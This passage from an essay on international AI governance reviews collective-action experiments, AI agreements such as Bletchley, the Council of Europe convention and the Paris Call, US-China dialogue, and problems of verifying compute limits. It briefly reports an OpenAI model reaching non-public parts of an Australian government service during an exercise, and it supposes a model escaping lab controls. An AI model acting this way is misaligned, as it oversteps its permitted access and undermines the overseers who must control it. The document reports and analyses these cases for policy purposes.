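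Half the groups knew that the threshold was 150. The other half knew only that it was between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel picked the exact threshold after they had paid. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, so the table combines groups with and without it.

| | Threshold known | Threshold unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups that avoided disaster** | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
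| **Average target proposed** | 151 chips | 167 chips |
| **Average number bought** | 153 chips | 79 chips |
| **Players who bought less than they pledged** | 2% | 79% |

The collapse happened because uncertainty about the threshold changes the payoffs, turning an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. When the threshold is 150 and everyone else has bought 15 chips, a player who buys one chip fewer saves €1 and loses €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The buyer pays €1 for the chip and gains 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and the usual 5. The ten players together gain €2, so all would be better off if everyone kept buying, but each does better by stopping.

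This result counts against the claim that a shared understanding of a danger is enough for cooperation. All the groups knew what the disaster was and how to avoid it, and those that failed had proposed higher targets than those that succeeded. The students came from one university and probably had more in common than any ten governments.

Later experiments qualify this result. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, cooperation succeeded when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and failed when it was wide. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested 750 people in groups of five over ten rounds. Uncertainty significantly reduced contributions when reaching the expected threshold took three quarters of the players' money,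 but not when it took half. Some groups were told halfway through that the threshold was closer than they had thought. They paid in more afterwards, but the results suggest that such a warning may still come too late to avoid the new threshold.

### Linking restraint to trade

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested a remedy that resembles the ozone treaty's trade ban. They had 600 students play a game in groups of five for 25 rounds. Each player handed in a red card to contribute to a common good or a black card to keep out. In the basic game, a black card always earned its owner 3 tokens more than a red one, though everyone did better if all five played red. After five rounds, the groups could vote to link the game to trade. If they did, contributors traded freely with one another but lost their trade with players who kept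 out.

In some groups, one vote could create the link. In others, it took three or four of the five votes, enough to make joining worthwhile for the rest, and everyone who had voted for the link had to contribute. The table gives the average share of players who contributed, including those in groups that never adopted the link.

| | First five rounds, no link | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Large gains from trade, one vote enough** | 40% | 79% |
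| **Large gains from trade, majority needed** | 44% | 96% |
| **Small gains from trade, one vote enough** | 46% | 59% |
| **Small gains from trade, majority needed** | 40% | 81% |

Linking worked best when trade was valuable and when players who voted for the link had to keep their word. When one player could impose the link and trade was worth little, more than half the groups failed to coordinate, and those groups rarely recovered. Groups that needed a majority to link were slower to try it but safer. The students never saw the words "trade" or "public good", so a story about why contributing was right cannot explain the improvement. The experiment also assumed that free trade would continue if nobody linked it to anything, which governments cannot take for granted.

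### Talk, moral appeals and identity

Other experiments suggest a larger role for ideas. David Sally's 1995 review of more than 100 experiments found that letting people talk face to face before a single decision raised cooperation by more than 45 percentage points on average, often in games where each player gained by defecting. In the threshold game, the students could only send each other numbers, which may be one reason their pledges meant so little.

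*"Do the Right Thing"* (2014), by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó, reports the experiment closest to this dispute. Some players in a contribution game read a message giving a moral reason to contribute, based either on the golden rule or on the greatest good for everyone. Others read advice to contribute without a moral reason, or received no message. The moral messages raised contributions, but the effect soon wore off unless players could also punish one another.

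The messages changed both how much people wanted to contribute and what they expected from others, which correspond to *m* and *p* in the weapons game. Punishment has a strong effect even on its own. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 that contributions fall over repeated rounds without punishment and rise with it, even though punishing someone costs the punisher money. The Dal Bós' result suggests that moral appeals add to the effect of penalties but are a poor substitute for them.

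There is also some evidence that a very broad shared identity helps people cooperate. For *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (2011), Nancy Buchan and colleagues ran a game with members of the public in six countries, including the United States, Russia and Iran. Players could keep their money, give it to a local group or give it to a pool that included people from other countries. Those who identified more strongly with the world as a whole gave more to the world pool, even after the researchers accounted for how much each player expected others to give. However, the researchers measured people's identities and could not assign them, so another trait may explain both the identity and the giving.

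### Students and governments

Losing €15 is a minor annoyance for a student. Ministers make decisions over years that affect other people's money and lives, and they answer to voters, generals and companies. Countries also differ greatly in power, whereas the players in the threshold and trade experiments all had the same options and payoffs.

In 2014 Brad LeVeck and colleagues tested 102 policy and business leaders, who had an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. In a game where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can accept or reject the offer, the leaders were *more* likely than students to reject low offers, even though rejection left both players with nothing. Experienced negotiators apparently care about getting a fair share, or have learned that appearing to care helps them.

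Laboratory games are most useful for showing which rule changes affect behaviour, and in which direction. The 18 out of 20 figure is not a forecast for governments. The finding that cooperation collapsed when the threshold became uncertain is more likely to apply to them, because it follows from incentives that governments can face too.

### Norms that take decades

Neither kind of evidence is good at detecting a norm that spreads slowly. A laboratory session ends long before a taboo could form, and no churches, schools or newspapers repeated the messages in the Dal Bós' experiment.

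Measuring a treaty's depth can also miss the effect of the norm behind it. If a norm persuades governments to give up a weapon and they then sign a treaty against it, Downs and colleagues would count the treaty as shallow, perhaps fairly, because the governments would have given up the weapon anyway.

Statistical comparisons can also miss a norm that influences countries outside a treaty. Suppose each member of a landmine treaty cuts its production from 100 mines to 10, while each non-member cuts its production from 100 to 30. Comparing the two groups credits the treaty with 20 of the 90 mines that each member stopped making. That figure is far too low if non-members cut back because mines had become shameful and the treaty helped make them so. It may be about right if they cut back because mines had become less useful, and production figures alone can't establish which explanation is correct.

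## What states have agreed on AI so far

A moral norm may take decades to form, and governments have been writing principles for artificial intelligence (AI) for less than ten years. Many countries have signed statements of shared values, similar to what believers in shared narratives recommend. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have also made a few narrow arrangements with each other, similar to what Woods recommended to European governments in 2018.

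### Principles that nearly everyone accepts

In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena compared 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations. Five principles each appeared in more than half of the documents: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed over what the principles meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice, so much of the agreement was only on abstract words. Most of the documents came from rich countries.

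UNESCO's members went further in November 2021, when all 193 adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It calls for governments to report on their progress but sets no penalties. UNESCO has since helped dozens of countries assess how ready they are for AI, which is useful to governments with little expertise of their own. One demanding clause calls for nobody to use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China joined the consensus, but its police still use facial recognition on a huge scale. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

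The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign. It requires parties to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a remedy when it doesn't. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including three members of the Council of Europe.

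The convention's requirements are weakest in the areas where states would find restraint hardest. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Each member also decides whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or to deal with them in some other way. By Downs and colleagues' measure, the treaty is shallow for most of the democracies that signed it, because their laws already protect the rights it lists.

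### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This is the closest governments have come to a shared story about the danger of AI. The declaration set no limits, but Britain and the United States announced institutes to test models, and 30 countries later nominated experts to advise on an international scientific report.

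At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a framework in 2025. These frameworks are probably the summits' clearest effect, though some companies had started before Seoul. Nobody can enforce the promises. *TIME* reported in August 2025 that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking them by releasing a model without timely safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

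The summits then focused less on danger, as their names suggest. Bletchley hosted the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In Paris about sixty countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, while the British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security. In New Delhi more than eighty countries, including the United States, endorsed a voluntary declaration that emphasised spreading the benefits of AI.

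France tried again with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", which commits a company to little if it decides for itself when testing is appropriate. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that Google and Meta did not sign.

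| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Not a member | Adopted |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Signed | Did not sign |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Signed | Signed |
| Paris Call (2026) | Did not sign | Did not sign |

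Elections explain much of the American column. Models became much more capable between the Bletchley and Paris summits, so there was more reason for concern, but Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden. A government may not feel bound by a moral story that its predecessor accepted, which is why the European democracies that Moravcsik studied wanted a court that could bind future governments.

### The UN and the Pope

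On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The appeal is not binding, and the US government had already rejected the idea behind it. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In February the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI over American objections.

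The fullest moral case from a world leader is Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), on protecting the human person in the age of AI. Encyclicals instruct Catholics but do not legally bind states, and this one is too recent for anyone to trace its effect on policy.

In October 2026, the Pope told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that the institutions to put them into practice, especially international ones, are missing (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, 2026). So he doesn't think a lack of shared principles is the main obstacle. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Xi Jinping and the Trump administration have said similar things, for different reasons.

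### The incident channel

American and Chinese officials have been talking about AI for three years. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) traces the talks to November 2023, when both governments accepted the need for them. Delegations met in Geneva six months later, with modest results. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the Geneva meeting stalled and want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

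The talks resumed under Trump. He and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

The two governments published separate accounts of the September agreement. China's text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". These make up the seventh of its eight items. The White House's version, which Stan quotes, has the same content but calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use that term.

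"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announces the executive order that made the name official a few days after the summit. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's response to the change. Beijing kept using the term "AI". In November, Xinhua's Chinese-language report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, used both terms. In it, Xi asks for artificial intelligence to stay under human control, and Trump proposes more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence".

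This difference hardly matters for a telephone line, but it would matter in a treaty that sets limits, because many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems that far exceed human abilities. A government could then argue that the treaty did not cover its current models.

China and the US didn't need a shared view of AI's dangers to agree to open an AI communication channel. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi took a more cautious tone in Washington, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, is more hopeful and sees the two countries starting to converge on the importance of AI safety. But its evidence includes statements by the heads of AI companies, who don't speak for their governments.

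EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said who would staff the U.S.-China channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. Nor had they announced a separate date for the November exchange. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American preparations, expected to discuss testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in charge of important decisions, but China's public summary mentioned neither topic.

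Christopher LaRoche argues in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. An incident in June 2026 shows how this might happen. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might well suspect American spies.

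### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, where they also joined Putin in repeating the 1985 statement on nuclear war. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in several ways: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

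These versions of the rule would have very different effects. Suppose an officer orders an attack, and a drone that has lost its radio link then chooses its own target. This would break a rule that requires human involvement in every military decision, but not one that requires it only in launching the operation. Armies that want autonomous drones would find the second version easy to accept.

In China's English account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, so the specific promise comes only from one American official. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how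 the promise will work.

A clearer promise came earlier, in November 2024, when the White House announced that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers a single decision, but it didn't require the United States to change anything, because keeping a human in control was already American policy.

The United States and China have been warier of wider agreements on military AI. At an international conference in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed principles for military AI, but China did not. At the next conference, in Spain in February 2026, both declined to sign. Each may find it easier to make a loose promise to its main rival than to accept a text that dozens of other countries have helped write.

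### The story of a race

The AI race is a rival moral story. In the American version, the main danger is that China will get the most powerful AI first, so the responsible thing is to stay ahead. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters. His government called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Bessent said after Shenzhen that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In 2017 China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, but its diplomats talk mostly about cooperation.

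In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned that merely describing AI development as a race could do harm, by making countries feel threatened and discouraging them from discussing the risks together. If the talk led to a real race, developers might cut corners on safety and conflict would become more likely. A winner might also have dangerous power over everyone else. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh urged researchers to describe AI development as a shared project that could benefit all countries.

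Their warning matters to the dispute about narratives because two governments can share the race story, each with the other as the villain, and it will push them apart. The story raises the value each government puts on being ahead, and in the two-state game, an assurance game turned back into a prisoner's dilemma once that value was high enough.

Events since 2018 support part of the warning. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. But his government still set up the dialogue despite the race story. American companies would also have commercial reasons to resist guardrails even if nobody talked about a race, so it is hard to say how much the story adds to that resistance. ÓhÉigeartaigh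 returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), questioning whether China was really racing for the decisive advantage that Americans feared.

Although US-China relations have recently warmed, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips on the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting. The restrictions also cover chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, as the rule's effective date. The leaders did not settle the dispute over chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

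Experts disagree about whether chip controls and safety talks can coexist. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks and have the two sides exchange technical advice without negotiating.

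Keeping chips out of the talks probably makes the talks easier to continue. But it also removes the most valuable thing the United States could offer, so the talks are unlikely to produce promises that require major concessions. However, China may want the chips less than Mallaby's proposal assumes. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own.

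### What would count as a test

The US–China arrangements and the Paris Call both include a promise of alerts about serious incidents, and neither limits what anyone may build, so the US–China arrangements don't deserve more credit just because rivals made them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating. Most of what countries have agreed on AI since Bletchley fits that description. No government is known to have given up an AI capability it badly wanted because of any of these texts.

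Self-interest should make some alerts reliable. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, Washington would have every reason to call at once and explain that nobody had ordered it. A better test of the channel is whether Washington would report a model that escaped its controls inside an American laboratory and was caught before it did any damage. A warning could help Chinese laboratories avoid the same accident, but Washington would have much less reason to give one, because it would embarrass an American company and might reveal what the company's models can do.

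Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. The two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The military understanding will be tested when waiting for a human puts an army at a disadvantage, such as when enemy drones arrive faster than officers can approve each shot. A test of the Paris Call will come when outside evaluators find a serious problem in a model just before a signatory wants to release it.

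Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States, which is hosting the summit, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

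## Which conditions for cooperation AI meets

Governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. Whether they could also agree to limit AI depends on much the same conditions as in the earlier cases, starting with what each government gains by holding back.

### When caution pays

The US government estimated that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did it. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, and whether acting alone would be worthwhile probably depends on the danger.

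Take accidents first. Suppose two countries, A and B, are developing powerful AI, and a country that is careful loses 4 through delays and lost business. If developers anywhere lose control of a system, each country loses 100. The table shows A's expected losses, using invented numbers and ignoring the small chance that both countries cause a disaster.

| Chance that a careless country causes a disaster | Both careful | Only A careful | Only B careful | Both careless |
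|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3% | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 5% | 4 | 9 | 5 | 10 |

If the risk is 1 per cent, both countries are better off careless and have nothing to negotiate. At 3 per cent they face a prisoner's dilemma, because A saves 1 by being careless whatever B does, but both would lose less if both were careful. At 5 per cent A is better off careful whatever B does. The governments may also disagree about the risk. If A believes it is 5 per cent and B believes it is 1 per cent, A will be careful and B won't, and A will still expect to lose 9.

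Accidents that mostly hurt the country responsible, such as a model shutting down the country's power grid, are easier to deal with because the government has reason to prevent them even without a treaty.

Misuse by third parties, by contrast, creates an assurance game, in which each country wants safeguards only if it expects the others to have them too. A terrorist who wants help making a pathogen will look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards. Suppose there are two countries, A and B, and an attack happens unless both have safeguards. Each country loses 1 by installing safeguards and 3 if there is an attack. If B has safeguards, A loses 1 with its own and 3 without them. If B has none, A loses 4 with safeguards and 3 without them. Cooperation gets harder with every new country or company that can build a capable model, because a single model with weak safeguards is enough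 for an attack.

Competition for military advantage looks most like the original weapons game, a prisoner's dilemma. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States would not want to give up that lead, and China would not want a freeze that made it permanent.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if each developer gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, and all would be better off if everyone held back. On his "Tragedy Index", a rough measure that depends on his own ratings, governing transformative AI scores worse than climate change or nuclear weapons. But at least one of these two conditions fails in the table's 1 per cent and 5 per cent cases and in the misuse example, so his diagnosis fits military rivalry better than it fits AI as a whole.

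Governments can't easily make a separate agreement for each danger, because the same AI model may help a hospital, a terrorist and an air force. A government that would accept a limit on training for safety reasons may refuse it for military ones. Limits on particular uses, such as the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, largely avoid this problem.

### Chips and markets

The ozone treaty's trade ban gave countries a reason to join, and restricting access to computer chips might do the same for an AI agreement. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises Epoch AI's finding that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in the chip supply. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together restrict essential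 inputs to countries that stayed out. Like the ozone treaty, the proposal combines a trade penalty with a side payment.

South Korea could escape the ozone trade ban by joining the treaty, but there is currently no AI treaty China could sign to get the best American chips. The chip controls may slow China down, but they give it no reason to accept limits on AI. Offering to lift them in return for a promise of restraint would give it a reason, but China could then use the chips to break that promise. The ozone treaty didn't carry this risk, because access to foreign markets did not help South Korea make CFCs in secret.

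Smugglers also get chips past export controls. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Its contributors include Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, which would benefit if the controls ended, but the smuggling figure gives some support to the claim that controls have not stopped the spread.

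Restricting market access might put more pressure on companies. A group of large economies could refuse to buy AI services from companies whose governments had not joined an agreement. That would hurt a company with foreign customers, but it would have little effect on an army or on a developer that offers its model as a free download. If the United States and China were on opposite sides, each would have a huge market of its own, and the ban might never reach the tipping point that brought hold-outs into the ozone treaty.

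### What inspectors could count

Satellites could count data centres much as they once counted missile silos. The largest data centres use about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces, so they are hard to hide. But a photograph can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Many proposals would therefore limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law on advanced AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

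凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, warned that a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had supported that number as a starting point, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. The company expects the change to affect it more than most rivals because it thinks it trains models more efficiently. That makes the advice more believable, though the efficiency claim also flatters the company.

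A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in just over two years, so developers could stay under a 10²⁶ limit and still build models that would take ten times as much compute today. In *backslashN's Shortform*, an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that clusters too small for a treaty to monitor may soon be dangerous, if they aren't already. A reply points out that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" models, so its largest may still exceed the threshold.

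Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls this loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, partly because it leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning. Radar Digital gives the example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which in his data had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

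Companies could also manipulate the loss figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable but have an infinitely bad measured loss. An auditor would spot that trick at once. To catch subtler ones, auditors would have to read the company's training algorithms and data, which are among its most valuable secrets.

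Coe and Vaynman's dilemma, that inspection can reveal too much, has already arisen within one country. METR's evaluators had extensive access to Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. This arrangement works if readers trust METR. An American and a Chinese laboratory would need an inspector that both governments trusted with such secrets, and none exists yet.

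A less intrusive method would be to check what companies use their chips for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job, its purpose and the computing time it takes. In its example, an AI company spends 66 per cent of its compute on making models more capable, and a slowdown would reduce this to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough to detect such a large change, but the method would not reveal a secret data centre that kept no logs.

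### How quickly a limit would date

AI models change within months, whereas embryos develop no faster now than when Britain adopted its 14-day limit. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. On METR's mostly software-based tasks, that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Changes to the ozone timetable bind members after six months, which is quick for a treaty, but the task length would roughly triple in that time. If the trend lasted, it would grow about a thousandfold over the three years that the pandemic agreement took to negotiate.

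The cost of AI is also falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives the decline as about 47 per cent a quarter. If a dangerous ability followed the same trend, a task that costs $1 million today would cost less than $6,000 in two years, and safeguards that relied on high costs to keep out small groups would not last long.

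A treaty could tighten its limits on a fixed schedule, but its drafters would have to predict the pace of AI progress, which has changed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in its index of benchmark scores accelerated by 90 per cent in April 2024. AI may now be adding to the acceleration by helping with research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

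Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts exaggerate what models can do in real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task lengths that forecasters extrapolate from METR's measure are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If he is right, negotiators have more time than the benchmarks suggest. But the problem with the 10²⁶ threshold doesn't depend on those benchmarks. California wrote the threshold into law in 2025, and a year later it didn't cover most of one leading company's new models.

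Limits can also become dangerous to lift. If companies may not train better models but keep discovering better methods, they build up a stock of unused improvements. Larsen and colleagues warn that a company that broke the limit, or waited for it to end, could then catch up very quickly, so the temptation to cheat would grow the longer the agreement lasted. They still support a limit on loss, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare.

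### Companies as parties

A few private companies decide what the leading AI models can do, how fast they are released and what safeguards they have. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) objects to asking what "we" should do about AI, because companies and states have different kinds of power and may have little reason to use it for a common purpose. Governments still control markets, infrastructure and the supply of chips, and they can regulate the companies.

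Companies have started something like reciprocity on their own. OpenAI published the loss curve for its models in November 2026, and Kaplan responded "in kind" with Anthropic's. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They would verify its safety practices and monitor figures such as the share of AI research that AI does, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

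Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests that the company will accept only a limited delay unless its rivals must wait too. American law could impose that rule on American companies, but only an agreement with Beijing would extend it to Chinese ones.

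### What a shared story could add

A moral story can't make training runs easier to count, but it could help with other parts of an agreement. A shared belief about the risk would matter most for payoffs. In the accident example, raising B's estimate of the risk from 1 to 5 per cent makes B careful without any penalty. B needs to share A's estimate, but not its religion or politics. A joint scientific assessment, like the one that preceded the ozone treaty, might therefore do more than a declaration of values.

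A story about fairness might help where cooperation depends on leverage. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to an analysis by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz cites. A group of rich countries that controlled the supply of chips would invite the same suspicion. An appeal to fairness would be more convincing if members also shared some of AI's benefits, as "Chips for Peace" proposes.

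Trust could also make more inspection acceptable. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Such trust can come from years of working together as well as from common values.

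Moral stories can also influence a company from within. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military footage. Google did not renew the contract, but the employees had put moral pressure on only one company. Others could still gain by taking the work, and the Pentagon continued the project with them.

### Whether values have to come first

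The World Internet Conference's report comes close to making shared values a precondition for cooperation. It describes a fragmented system in which countries have different priorities and some treat AI as a zero-sum contest. It proposes a UN-centred framework based on broad consensus and a "shared future for humankind". Boudreaux's condition is narrower. He thinks a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unlikely for AI until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they gain from restraint. That understanding could consist entirely of beliefs about strategy and self-interest.

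Finke gives a more practical reason to discuss an agreement's purpose early. Governments that limit AI will eventually have to decide when to relax the limits. If one signed because it feared losing control of AI and another because it feared unemployment, a breakthrough in controlling AI would satisfy only the first. Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing it. Governments could then start without fully agreeing on their reasons, but they would have to return to the question later.

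Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and Yi Zeng led the World Internet Conference's report, but in 2020 they and three colleagues argued that practical cooperation does not require agreement on principles. They thought people often mistake misunderstandings between East Asia and the West for deep conflicts of values. One of their examples is China's 2017 plan to become "a primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030. Some English translations changed this to "the world's primary" centre, and a former head of Google then told an audience that China planned to dominate the industry. Better translation could prevent some unnecessary alarm, even though the rivalry would remain.

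They also argued that cultures can support the same rule for different reasons, and that this may make the rule stronger. Critics have replied that such rules may be so thin that they have hardly any moral content. This should worry negotiators less than philosophers, because a thin rule, such as one against letting software launch a nuclear missile, can still be useful.

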